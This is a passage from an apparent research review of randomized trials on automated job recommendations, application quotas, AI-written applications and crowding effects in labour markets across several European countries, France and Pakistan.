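- 8% of the comparison group had reached the earnings threshold after nine months, and the share was 3 points higher in the treatment group.

Both differences were significant at the 10% level only at some horizons, and neither was significant in the full sample of 1,394. The gains appeared to be limited to people who had been out of work for more than 18 months.

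The differences also shrank with time. When the data ended in January 2021, 34% of searchers in the treatment group and 33% in the comparison group had found some kind of job. Across everyone randomized, 15% of each group had reached the earnings threshold. Among searchers who found a stable job, those with suggestions took 130 days on average and the others took 167. The suggestions may therefore have helped people find work sooner more than they helped additional people find work. Five weeks less unemployment is a real benefit, but a smaller one than a job the person would never have found otherwise.

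The published version, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026), *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, calls the effects positive and large. The statistically significant estimates are likely to be too high, however, because only a big estimate can reach significance in a trial of this size.

About half of the stable jobs were in occupations that require no qualifications, and the suggestions raised that share by up to 19 percentage points. The researchers concluded from the earnings result that this did not mean lower pay. The result is evidence against the worst case, in which people swap decent jobs for a few hours of badly paid work, but the earnings threshold is too low to show whether pay fell. Someone working 16 hours a week at the minimum wage passes it in six months, and someone earning three times as much is counted the same way.

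Past job moves are a poor guide for people who have little work history or whose last job suited them badly. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) therefore ran a Swiss trial with just over 1,250 participants, comparing suggestions based on experience with suggestions based on a skills profile measured at enrolment. Both kinds of suggestion tended to improve job-finding rates, and the skills-based kind worked particularly well for people with limited experience or a mismatched previous job. However, the overall gains were not statistically significant, and the significant results came from subgroups. The reported gains are also limited to job finding, so they don't show whether a better fit with a person's skills led to better pay or a longer stay in the job, which are the main benefits expected from matching on skills.

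### The Dutch trial for people in occupations with poor prospects

The best evidence on hours and pay comes from *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with the Dutch public employment service, UWV. The researchers chose 21 occupations with very few vacancies per job seeker, including receptionist, taxi driver and graphic designer, and randomized all 30,129 eligible people looking for work in them. Two-thirds got an email in April 2021 and a reminder in May.

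The email told people how poor their prospects were in their chosen occupation and listed seven to nine alternatives. The researchers picked these from the most common occupation changes in millions of résumés, keeping only occupations where work was currently easy to find. Each alternative came with a coloured bar showing its job prospects, two of the main skills it required, and a note if it had a low risk of automation. Half of the treatment group also got a link to a motivational video, which hardly anyone watched. Almost 80% opened at least one of the emails.

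The email gave many job seekers new information. In a survey before the trial, 78% were not searching in any of the occupations that the email would suggest. People put their chance of an offer at about 10% per application whether an occupation had many vacancies or few, although applications in occupations with more vacancies led to more interviews.

After 18 months, employment in the main sample was 5.2% higher in the treatment group than in the comparison group, monthly hours were 6.0% higher and monthly earnings were 6.4% higher. Since hours and earnings rose by at least as much as employment, the extra work doesn't appear to have come from jobs with fewer hours or lower pay. The figures imply that hours per employed person rose by about 0.8% and pay per hour by about 0.4%, both close to zero. These outcomes were chosen in advance, and the trial's registration, *Occupational advice for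 job seekers in the Netherlands*, lists them as primary outcomes along with benefit receipt. Job duration is not a primary outcome.

The choice of sample is a weaker point of the study. The headline figures cover 10,738 people, about a third of those randomized. Belot and colleagues excluded people in occupations where work was scarce mainly because of the pandemic, although they had registered that split in advance as a comparison between subgroups. They also excluded people who had any work just before the first email, mainly because the treatment and comparison groups had differed in hours worked before the trial began. Both exclusions are defensible, but a service that emailed everyone in occupations where work is scarce shouldn't count on a 5% gain.

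On average, the suggested occupations also had higher wages, more full-time hours and fewer temporary contracts than the ones people were leaving. The researchers had chosen occupations where work was easy to find and that were realistic moves, and in the Netherlands in 2021 these criteria also led towards better jobs. The same criteria could lead towards worse jobs in places where the easiest jobs to get are in warehouses with high turnover.

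Everyone in this trial was free to ignore the email. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak (2022) studied what happens when Dutch job seekers are required to search more broadly. According to Belot and colleagues, their work shows that this requirement can lower job-finding rates, especially when people get little guidance on where to look. One possible reason is that people may apply for jobs they don't want or can't get to meet the requirement, which leaves less time for other applications. The two Dutch studies also differed in their participants and the kind of help given, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of obligation. Still, the results are a reason not to make successful advice mandatory.

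### Bob Emploi: advice without vacancies

*Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) tested Bob Emploi, a French website that the non-profit Bayes Impact built with data from the public employment service. The website assessed a person's situation, recommended occupations and places to target, and sent tips, reminders and encouragement, but it did not list vacancies.

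Anyone in France could use the website, so the researchers randomized encouragement to use it. Of 212,277 job seekers, 56.3% got an invitation to an information session in spring or early summer 2017, along with three emails. About 27% of those invited opened an account or attended the session, versus 0.2% of the comparison group.

The researchers followed everyone for 18 months and found no effect on stable employment or employment overall. People didn't search for longer, or in more occupations or places. They made slightly more use of the employment service's own websites and caseworkers, and reported feeling somewhat more supported but slightly less motivated. In the comparison group, 69% had been too optimistic about how soon they would find work, and the website's assessment of people's prospects did not reduce this overoptimism.

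The estimates are precise enough for Ben Dhia and colleagues to rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of people who had some work within 18 months, and a fall of more than two days in time unemployed. These limits are averages over everyone invited to use the website, but only 27% used it. Dividing by that share gives limits of about 1.5 points and one week per user. The trial therefore rules out large gains for users, but not a gain as small as the Swedish effect of 0.4 points.

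In 2022 the researchers concluded that enthusiasm for such platforms should be toned down. The newer version, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues' *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (2026), reports the same lack of effect and suggests combining coaching with specific job recommendations. The Swedish and Manchester trials, where suggestions led straight to vacancies, fit that idea. The Dutch trial fits it less well, because its emails contained no vacancies either, yet it produced the largest gains for which there is solid evidence. The difference could be that the Dutch message was short and specific, that it arrived by email, or that it went to people whose own occupation offered little work.

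### Did any trial find more hires and worse jobs?

None of them reported this. The Swedish and Dutch results are evidence against large harm, because the Swedish interval excludes a fall in average earnings of more than about 0.2%, and Dutch earnings rose. But a trial can easily miss a moderate fall in job quality, because the extra jobs are a small share of all the jobs people find.

If an intervention raises employment by 5%, as in the Netherlands, about one job in twenty is additional. If those jobs pay 20% less than the rest, average pay among the employed falls by only 1%. Detecting that fall by the usual statistical standards would take about 39,000 employed people in each group, assuming the standard deviation of monthly pay is half its average. The main Dutch sample was too small for this, with 10,738 people altogether, not all of whom found work. With the Swedish employment gain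 of 0.7%, the same calculation gives more than two million employed people in each group.

Measuring total earnings avoids comparing different sets of workers, but the estimates are still imprecise. In Sweden, zero lies well inside the interval for the earnings effect. The data are therefore compatible with extra jobs that paid about as well as other jobs, or with extra jobs that added almost nothing to earnings.

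Recommendations can also change which job people take when they would have found one anyway, and there are many more such people. The Swedish wage comparison also covers them, and it makes an average pay loss of more than about 5% at recommended workplaces unlikely. But the trial might not detect a 3% loss, which a worker would certainly notice if it lasted for years.

These trials all compared recommendations with no recommendations, or one source of suggestions with another. The Swedish system targeted clicks, and the British and Dutch suggestions relied mainly on moves that other workers had made. None of the trials steered one group towards the jobs they were most likely to get and another towards jobs that pay well and last, so adding participants would not show how the choice of target affects later employment. Comparing results across countries would not show this either, because the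 people, the labour markets and the form of the advice also differed.

The 18-month follow-up is also short for studying careers. A job that pays less at first but leads to promotion would look like a loss, and a dead-end job with a good starting wage would look like a gain. Longer follow-up is possible. CDI's *Job information changes students' occupational interest in the Netherlands* describes an experiment in which students got information about pay and job openings in occupations that interested them. They became more likely to enrol in education or training, and those who enrolled were more likely to have higher-paid work up to four years later. Unemployed people with bills to pay are in a different position from students choosing a course, but researchers could follow both groups with much the same earnings records.

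No randomized trial of AI career assistants such as Indeed's Career Scout seems to have reported later pay or job duration yet. The evidence on steering and later employment therefore comes from older, simpler tools, which the table below compares. A dash means the published abstract gives no figure.

| Trial | What people got | What the recommendations were based on | Work outcomes measured | Longest follow-up | Effect on employment |
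|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2021–22 | Vacancies | Clicks by similar people | Employment, earnings, monthly pay, job duration | 3–14 months | Up 0.6–0.7% |
| Edinburgh | Occupations, with vacancies | Common job moves, similar skills | Interviews, job finding | 12 weeks | None detected; interviews up 44% |
| Greater Manchester, 2019–20 | Occupations, with vacancies | Common job moves, similar skills, jobs needing no qualifications | Job lasting six months, earnings threshold | About 1–2 years | Stable jobs up 3–5 points among searchers at 8–10 months; little difference by the end |
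| Netherlands, 2021 | Occupations, by email | Common job moves, good current prospects | Employment, hours, earnings | About 20 months | Up 5.2% at 18 months in the main sample |
| Switzerland | Occupations | Past experience or a skills profile | Job finding | – | Tended to rise; significant only in some subgroups |
| France (Bob Emploi), 2017 | Job-search advice, occupations and places | Personal profile and labour market data | Any job, stable job, time unemployed | 18 months | None detected |

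## What happens when applications are the target

The Swedish recommender raised applications to the jobs it suggested far more than it raised employment, so anyone who judged it by those applications would have overrated it. Yet many benefit agencies require unemployed people to send a set number of applications each month, and job platforms rank vacancies by how likely people are to apply, or charge per application.

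A quota gives job seekers a reason to apply that has nothing to do with the job, because they risk a benefit cut if they fall short. When a platform makes applying quicker, jobs with poorer odds become worth a try. In both cases, the extra applications would probably come from people who want the job less or suit it less, so employers would learn less from the fact that someone applied.

Pricing also gives platforms incentives. Indeed charges employers for each application, while Freelancer.com, a large marketplace for short remote jobs, charges workers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that free members could send 6 bids a month, while $4.99 bought 50 and $8.95 bought 100. A tight limit encourages people to choose carefully, but the $8.95 plan also included an AI tool that wrote the application in one click. No published experiment seems to have isolated the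 effect of such pricing, so concern about it is based on incentives rather than measured harm.

### Application quotas in Switzerland

Arni and Schiprowski (2018), in *Job Search Requirements, Effort Provision and Labor Market Outcomes*, studied 96,833 people who became unemployed in four Swiss cantons between 2010 and 2014. Two or three weeks after someone registers, a caseworker sets the number of applications that person must send each month, which averaged 8.3 in the study. Job seekers list their applications on a form and attach copies. Caseworkers check that the applications meet a minimum standard and occasionally phone an employer, but the central database keeps only the total.

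Job seekers respond to application quotas. Before the first meeting, the median job seeker sent five applications a month, and about 15% sent none. In the first month under the quota, 42% sent exactly the required number, 43% sent more and 15% sent fewer.

Arni and Schiprowski compared job seekers in the same office whose caseworkers tended to set higher or lower quotas. Comparing people by their own quotas would be misleading, because caseworkers seem to set higher ones for people who are harder to place. Offices assign job seekers to caseworkers mostly by caseload, occupation or chance, so whether a person gets a strict caseworker is largely luck once occupation and age are taken into account. This isn't a randomized trial, but the comparison is fairly convincing because strict caseworkers did not differ detectably from others in how often they assigned training or suggested vacancies.

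When the quota rose by one application a month, people sent about 0.67 more. Their unemployment was 7 days shorter and they started work 10 days sooner, both reductions of about 3%. They also took more of the jobs advertised by the employment service, perhaps because caseworkers can easily check those applications.

Earnings in the first three months of work did not change. The period of employment that followed was 0.6 days (0.3%) shorter, a small loss compared with the ten days of work gained at the start. However, the researchers counted at most 300 days of each employment period, and a period ended only when the person stopped working altogether, so someone who moved from one bad job to another counted as continuously employed. The result is good evidence against a quick return to unemployment, but weak evidence about whether the job suited the person.

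The quota shortened unemployment by 10 days for people who had sent few applications before the first meeting, and by about half as much for the rest. The effect was also larger for people with less education and for those from low-skilled service work, such as cleaning and restaurants. Arni and Schiprowski suggest that specialists have fewer suitable vacancies to apply for and depend more on the quality of each application. Benefit sanctions also rose, but the researchers roughly estimate that the increase explains only about half a day of the seven-day effect.

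These estimates apply when one person's quota rises and everyone else's stays the same. If a country raised every quota, the extra applications would compete with one another, and the gain could be smaller. The estimates also cover only a small increase in an existing quota. Arni and Schiprowski note that studies of the introduction of monitored job search tend to find that people end up in worse jobs, and they cite Petrongolo's *The Long-term Effects of Job Search Requirements*, on Britain's 1996 reform.

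A quota on the number of applications at least leaves people free to decide where to apply, unlike the Dutch requirement to search more broadly. *Empirical Evaluation of Broader Job Search Requirements for Unemployed Workers*, by van der Klaauw and Vethaak, reports that the extra caseworker meeting in the Dutch experiment raised job finding overall, but that the requirement itself reduced it.

### The case for more applications

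The best evidence that people apply too little comes from Job Talash, a job platform in Lahore, Pakistan. For *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues (2024) recruited 9,838 people through a household survey, including many who were not looking for work. The platform texted them about new vacancies they qualified for in occupations they had chosen. A random half also got a call asking whether they wanted to apply, while the comparison group had to phone the platform to apply. The callers were told not to encourage anyone, and in most rounds they gave no extra information.

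The calls raised the share of vacancies that people applied to from about 0.2% to 1.5%. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 600% increase, but its results table implies slightly more than 700%.) Interviews rose almost in proportion. Of the extra applications, 5.9% led to an interview, compared with 6.3% of applications in the comparison group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The extra interviews were for jobs about as good as the others, judged by pay, hours, commute and fit.

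The extra applications did not do worse, which suggests that people had not already been applying to all their best options. Vyborny and colleagues think that the effort of starting an application varies a great deal, and that illness, stress or housework can put someone off applying to anything that month, including good vacancies. People in the comparison group applied to fewer than one in 200 of the best-paid fifth of vacancies they received.

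Whether extra applications helped depended on where people sent them. In another experiment on the platform, the researchers encouraged people to search more randomly, and the chance that an extra application led to an interview fell sharply. The phone calls worked because they made it easier to start an application while letting people choose among vacancies that already fitted them.

The results show a gain in interviews, but not yet in jobs. In a survey conducted an average of 40 months after the start, employment was 1 percentage point higher among people who got calls (95% interval −2.8 to 5.0 points), and fewer than half of the participants responded. The baseline was also very low, with people in the comparison group sending an average of 0.23 applications each through the platform. Other job seekers were no less likely to get an interview when they competed against more of the extra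 applications, but most of the firms' applicants came from outside the platform, so the researchers could have missed some harm.

Job Talash also built every CV from the same template. It made applying easier without changing what employers could read about an applicant, whereas AI writing tools do change it.

### Better writing without more applications

Help with writing can benefit job seekers without increasing the number of applications they send. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) randomized 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. Half got software that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style in their profiles, which serve as their résumés. The software could not write a profile for them.

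In the first month, employers hired 8% more of the job seekers who had the writing software than of those who didn't (95% interval: 3% to 13%). Hired workers who had the software also earned 10% more an hour, although Wiles and colleagues attribute this to a change in who found work. Job seekers with the software did not send more applications. Employers seemed equally satisfied with both groups, so the researchers concluded that clearer writing helps employers recognize ability and doesn't trick them into hiring weaker workers.

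The evidence on satisfaction is less conclusive than it looks. In an earlier version of the paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) reported average private ratings of 8.84 out of ten with the software, with an interval from 8.74 to 8.94, and 8.835 without it. But the extra hires were only about 7% of hires in the group with the software. If employers had rated them a full point lower than the others, the average would have fallen by about 0.07 and stayed within that interval. The researchers also stated that the trial could detect extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse, which is hard to reconcile with an interval this wide.

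### When AI writes the application

A generative tool can write a new cover letter for every vacancy, which affects how many applications people send and what employers can learn from each one. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter responded to the job post, on a scale from 0 to 18. The table compares the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the last three rows, the later figures cover only jobs posted from late March 2024.

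| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Chance that an application wins the job (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Chance that the employer hires anyone (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Median time between opening the job post and applying | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
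| Price cut with the same effect as a much better-tailored letter | $26 | $15 |

"Much better-tailored" here means one standard deviation higher on the score. The average bid was about $149 in the earlier period. Before ChatGPT, tailoring a letter took time, and workers who spent more time on their applications were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to value tailored letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time, and in the later period tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

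Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. These are predictions from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, not observed changes. In the real market, tailoring lost much, but not all, of its value.

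ChatGPT may not explain the whole doubling in applications per job either. About 134,000 workers applied in the later period, compared with 92,000 in the earlier one, even though the earlier period was three months longer. AI could have brought in some of the additional workers by making it easier to apply or to code, but a weak job market for programmers could have done so too.

Cui and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of AI writing because they studied the April 2023 launch of Freelancer.com's own tool, which only some members could use. Access made letters more tailored. It may also have raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 5%, but that estimate was not robust. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers'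 past records on the platform, which favours established workers over newcomers. The researchers found no change in wages or in the total number of interviews or hires. If the tool did help its users get callbacks, they probably gained at other applicants' expense.

Most users sent the AI's draft with little or no editing. A given worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer on the draft, but this may be because people take more care over jobs they are likely to get.

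Other experiments also suggest that AI makes applicants harder to tell apart. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, found that generative AI made evaluators 4–9% less able to distinguish skilled candidates from weaker ones, according to Columbia Business School. In *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters.

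Reliable 2026 figures on applications per vacancy do not seem to be public. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that applications were up 45% year on year in 2025, but that total isn't adjusted for the number of vacancies. *Is better communication the solution to application overload* (Tilo, 2026) describes a Monster poll of just over 1,000 job seekers, in which 48% said they often apply to many jobs quickly instead of concentrating on a few that match their skills.

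### When one more application helps

Suppose N equally suitable people apply for a job, and the employer hires one of them with probability h. Each applicant's chance is h/N. If one more applies, that person's chance is h/(N + 1), but the expected number of hires rises only if h does. Otherwise, the newcomer's chance comes entirely from lowering the other applicants' chances.

On Freelancer.com, applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7 and the hiring rate fell to 0.97 of its earlier level. The formula therefore predicts that the chance of being hired per application would fall to 0.97 × 28.9/62.7, or 0.45, of its earlier level, which is almost exactly the fall Galdin and Silbert measured. A typical worker would have had to send 2.2 times as many applications to expect the same number of jobs. Each worker still had a reason to send more, because sending fewer while everyone else sent more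 would have been worse.

An extra application can do more than shift chances from one job seeker to another if the job might otherwise stay unfilled, or if the sender suits it better than the existing applicants. This is most likely when the sender has been making few applications, as in Lahore and among the less active Swiss job seekers. It is least likely when the employer already has more applications from suitable people than it will read. On Freelancer.com, employers received about 34 more applications per job but considered only about five more.

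Horton and Vasserman's *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* points out that a person deciding whether to apply ignores what the employer would gain from the match. She also has no reason to consider how applying reduces other applicants' chances. The first omission leads to too few applications and the second to too many, so which one matters more has to be measured in each market.

*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports a field experiment in an online labour market. Some jobs had a cap on the number of applicants, which employers could remove with one click. Applicant numbers fell by 11%, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. The applications that the cap prevented would apparently have taken job seekers effort without helping employers.

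Platforms can also affect where applications go. In *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026) ran experiments on a large job board, showing job seekers how many people had already applied for a vacancy. Seeing this number led them to send more applications and to favour vacancies with few applicants.

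## What happens when many job seekers get the same advice

Advice that would suit one job seeker can be wrong when many receive it, because hiring probabilities estimated from past applications no longer hold if a recommender sends far more people than usual to the same vacancy.

Suppose ten employers each want to hire one of 100 warehouse clerks. The first employer has a 10% chance of finding any given clerk acceptable, each of the other nine has an 8% chance, and each employer picks at random among the acceptable applicants. Past vacancies like these drew ten applicants each. With ten applicants, the probability that the first employer finds someone acceptable is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so each applicant has a 6.5% chance of getting the job. The same calculation gives 5.7% for each of the other nine employers.

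The first vacancy is the best one for every clerk, so a system that ranks vacancies for each clerk separately shows it to all 100. If they all apply, the predictions add up to 6.5 hires, but the employer has only one job, so each clerk's real chance is 1%. Sending ten clerks to each employer would lead to about 5.7 hires, although ninety of the clerks would get a vacancy that looks slightly worse for them.

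The harm depends on how many people follow the advice. In the French field tests, application rates were below 1%. At that rate, showing a vacancy to 100 people brings less than one application on average, which is too few to cause crowding.

Crowding is one form of displacement, in which one job seeker gains at another's expense. An ordinary randomized trial can't detect it. If advice raises employment by one point among the people who get it and lowers it by one point in an equally large comparison group, the trial shows a gain of two points, but total employment hasn't changed.

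### Measuring displacement among French graduates

To measure displacement, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't compete with the people getting help. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) created one by randomizing twice. They studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive job-search help to young graduates who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. They first randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they randomly chose which individuals in each market would get the offer.

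After eight months, graduates who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same markets who weren't. But the graduates who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in markets where nobody got help. An ordinary trial would have measured only the 2.5-point difference. Graduates who were offered help did only about 0.4 points better than those in markets where nobody got it. The 2.5-point advantage was gone after a year.

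The evidence of displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that it grew with the share of graduates who were offered counseling, as one would expect it to if displacement were the cause. The loss did vary with the state of the job market, reaching 7.7 points where competition was fiercest, according to *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials.

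That pattern fits the researchers' model of hiring, in which each additional worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before. When people search harder, employers therefore create fewer new jobs than the extra search would fill. Some of the people who search harder then take jobs that others would have got, especially when jobs are scarce. In standard models of job search, employers create enough new jobs that nobody loses.

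### The Danish dashboard

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, used the same two-stage design to test automated advice across Denmark. Their trial covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment insurance on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to Jobnet, the Danish employment service's website, at least once a week, and the researchers put a small dashboard on the page that opened after login.

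One group saw the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they had said they wanted. Another saw up to three alternative occupations. The researchers chose these from the most common occupation changes among unemployed Danes in 2013–16, leaving out occupations with too few vacancies or with educational barriers. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the website.

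In ten municipalities, everyone was in the control group. In 44 others, 60% of job seekers got one of the three kinds of advice, and in the remaining 44, 90% did. Because people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, the researchers calculated the share of job seekers who got advice in each municipality and those bordering it. The share ranged from 10% to 91%. The table shows how much more people who got advice earned over the following year than people who didn't, in areas with a similar share.

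| Share of local job seekers with advice | Occupational recommendations | Vacancy information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +8.7% | +8.5% | +7.8% |
| 50–75% | +0.8% | +2.1% | 0.0% |
| Above 75% | −1.4% | −0.5% | −0.6% |

Working hours followed the same pattern. In the areas with the lowest shares, they rose by about 9.5% for people who got either kind of advice alone and by 6.6% for people who got both. Across the whole country, only vacancy information had a significant effect on earnings after a year, raising them by 1.9%. An ordinary trial would therefore have missed that the gains were large in some places and absent in others.

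In Denmark, giving advice to more job seekers hurt others who had received it. People with similar profiles saw the same suggestions and applied in the same occupations. Where few job seekers had advice, those who did applied in occupations with fewer applications per vacancy than the control group did. The estimates imply that this advantage disappears once about 65% of local job seekers have advice, and that above this share, those with advice face more competition than the control group. People without advice did slightly better when more of their neighbours had it, perhaps because those neighbours competed with them less, but this gain was significant only at the 10% level.

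These estimates also give a rough idea of how many people should get advice. Let T be the share of job seekers who get occupational recommendations. Compared with a place where nobody gets advice, the researchers' linear model puts the yearly gain, in Danish kroner, at

- 18,412 − 18,283 × T for each person with recommendations
- 7,915 × T for each person without them

If T is the share of job seekers who get recommendations, weighting the gains for people with and without them by T and 1 − T gives an average gain of 26,327 × T − 26,198 × T² per job seeker. This is highest when half of job seekers get recommendations, at about 6,600 kroner, or 4.5% of average earnings. It is almost zero when everyone gets them. The exact optimum is uncertain because the calculation treats the uncertain gain for people without recommendations as exact, and no area reached full coverage.

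The size of the Danish gains is also open to doubt. In the first four weeks, occupational recommendations raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations from 26.5% to about 27.1%. It is hard to see how such a small shift could raise earnings by nearly 9%, although the applications people register on the site may not capture all of their search. Comparatively few people lived in areas where under half of job seekers had advice. The same researchers put the gains in those areas at "more than 5%" in a short summary for IZA World of Labor.

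The evidence that gains shrink as more people get advice is stronger. The pattern holds for all three kinds of advice, and the researchers found no significant difference between the same areas among people who had been unemployed a year earlier.

In their conference slides, Altmann and colleagues report that the additional employment from vacancy information was mostly in jobs paying the equivalent of 25,000–30,000 kroner for full-time work. They report no evidence that it crowded out high-wage jobs.

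### A French algorithm built to maximize total employment

The Danish system did not limit how many people it sent towards the same occupation. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) built such limits into the objective. They worked with La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), a website of the French public employment service that predicts which firms will hire in which occupations, including firms that haven't advertised a vacancy.

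Their algorithm had to decide which firms to recommend to which people. It used a simple model of what happens after a recommendation:

chance of a hire ≈ a^d × q(A/V) × b^d

Here d is the number of steps between the occupation a person wants and the one the firm is hiring for, where each step is a move between closely related occupations. The person applies with probability a^d. The firm looks at only a share q of its applications, and q falls as expected applications A rise relative to predicted hires V. The firm accepts an applicant it has looked at with probability b^d. The researchers set a and b at either 0.82 or 0.94. With both at 0.82, a distance of two steps alone cuts the chance of a hire by 55%.

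For each local labour market, the algorithm looked for the recommendation probabilities that would maximize the expected number of hires across all job seekers and firms. A lottery with those probabilities then chose the firms each person saw. A firm with many expected hires therefore appeared in more emails, but not in everyone's.

In November and December 2019, the researchers emailed recommendations to 533,557 job seekers and compared them with 266,740 who got no emails. The recommendations covered 38,810 establishments. Over the next four months, until France's first Covid lockdown, job finding changed as follows:

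| Type of job | Share finding one without emails | Change with emails (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 19% | +0.08 | 0.42 |
| Short-term contract | 15% | +0.14 | 0.09 |
| Long-term contract | 4% | −0.07 | 0.16 |

The trial is known for a 1% rise in job finding, but that rise applies only to short-term contracts, and the evidence for it is weak. The fall in long-term contracts could also be due to chance. If both estimates were right, the emails would have produced more hires but less stable jobs. The algorithm's objective did not guard against this because it gave every hire the same value. But the algorithm did tend to recommend firms that pay comparable workers more, according to the researchers' July 2024 slides, *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market*.

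The overall effect was small mainly because the emails barely changed where people applied. People applied to 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, but they would have applied to about 6.2% anyway. But applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to lead to a hire. About one in 143 did, compared with one in 386 for the platform's firms in general.

To test for crowding, Behaghel and colleagues randomly varied how often the algorithm recommended each firm. Firms in one group appeared in emails to about 41 job seekers on average, and firms in the other group appeared in emails to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77% of the time in the first group and 0.66% in the second, a relative fall of 13% that was significant only at the 10% level.

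Crowding alone cannot explain a fall that large. The researchers estimate that the additional recommendations raised applications per firm by only about 4%. Even if each firm had a fixed number of jobs, 4% more applicants would lower each applicant's chance of getting one by about 4%. The rest of the fall may be random variation, or the additional applicants may have suited the firms less well. The researchers also compared whole labour markets with and without the emails, but the direct effect was too small for the comparison to reveal displacement.

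### Why Sweden found little crowding

The click-trained recommender in Sweden, which raised employment slightly, seems to have caused little displacement. Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomized vacancies as well as job seekers, so they could check whether people without suggestions were less likely to get jobs the system was suggesting to others. They estimate that congestion accounted for only about 0.05 percentage points of a 2% effect on employment at the suggested workplaces. They also left some local markets out of the trial, and a comparison with those markets showed no large displacement among employers. The abstract of the later version also reports "limited congestion effects".

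The most likely reason is that few extra people applied for each job. Vacancies that the Swedish system could suggest received about 2% more applications. The suggestions also differed from person to person and left out the most popular vacancies. In Denmark, by contrast, everyone looking for the same kind of work drew on the same short list of alternative occupations, and the dashboard reappeared at every login for months.

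The kind of help also affects who loses out. Counsellors in France helped graduates compete for jobs that other graduates wanted too, so graduates without counselling lost out. Danish recommendations moved people into other occupations, where they competed with others who had received the same advice. The state of the labour market also matters, since the French programme displaced the most people where jobs were scarce.

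People in the Swedish study were free to ignore the suggestions, so its result does not show that recommenders are harmless at every scale. If job seekers let an AI assistant choose and send their applications, far more of them might follow the same ranking, and the hiring probabilities behind it would become less reliable. Some of the employment gain from the Dutch emails about alternative occupations could also have come at the expense of other job seekers, so a wider programme might achieve less.

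### Limits and joint assignment

A service can reduce crowding by limiting how many people it shows each vacancy. The limit should depend on how many of them are expected to apply, because people compete for a job by applying, not by seeing it. If 0.5% of people apply to a vacancy they see and the service wants about ten applicants, it can show the vacancy to about 2,000 people.

Once a vacancy reaches its limit, the next person gets her second choice, even if she needed the first one more than the people before her did. As an alternative, Bied and colleagues suggest optimal transport, a mathematical method first developed for moving goods at the lowest total cost. It assigns all recommendations together. The service scores every pair of person and vacancy as usual, then chooses the assignment with the highest total score while giving each person the right number of recommendations and keeping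 every vacancy within its limit.

An example with three people and three vacancies shows the difference. The invented numbers are each person's predicted chance of being hired, in percent, under normal competition.

| | Vacancy 1 | Vacancy 2 | Vacancy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Ben | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloé | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Separate rankings send Ana, Ben and Chloé all to vacancy 1, for a total score of 27. Suppose the service allows one person per vacancy and serves people in alphabetical order. Ana gets vacancy 1, Ben gets vacancy 2 and Chloé gets vacancy 3, and the total falls to 20. Optimal transport swaps Ana's and Ben's vacancies, while Chloé keeps vacancy 3. Ana's score falls by one point and Ben's rises by five, which brings the total to 24.

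The simple limit nominally reduces individual fit by 26%, and joint assignment reduces it by 11%. The real loss is smaller, because the 27 points are based on normal competition, which would not hold if everyone applied for vacancy 1. The loss is also uneven, since Ben loses nothing and Chloé loses two points. Neither Ana nor Chloé would know that the service had ranked another vacancy higher for her.

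How much fit job seekers lose when they are steered to different vacancies depends on how similar their alternatives are. In *ReCon* (2023), Mashayekhi and Lijffijt build optimal transport into the training of a job recommender, so that it learns both to spread recommendations across vacancies and to match preferences. On two real job-market datasets, it did well on measures of both. The tests used existing data, so they can't show whether more people would find work.

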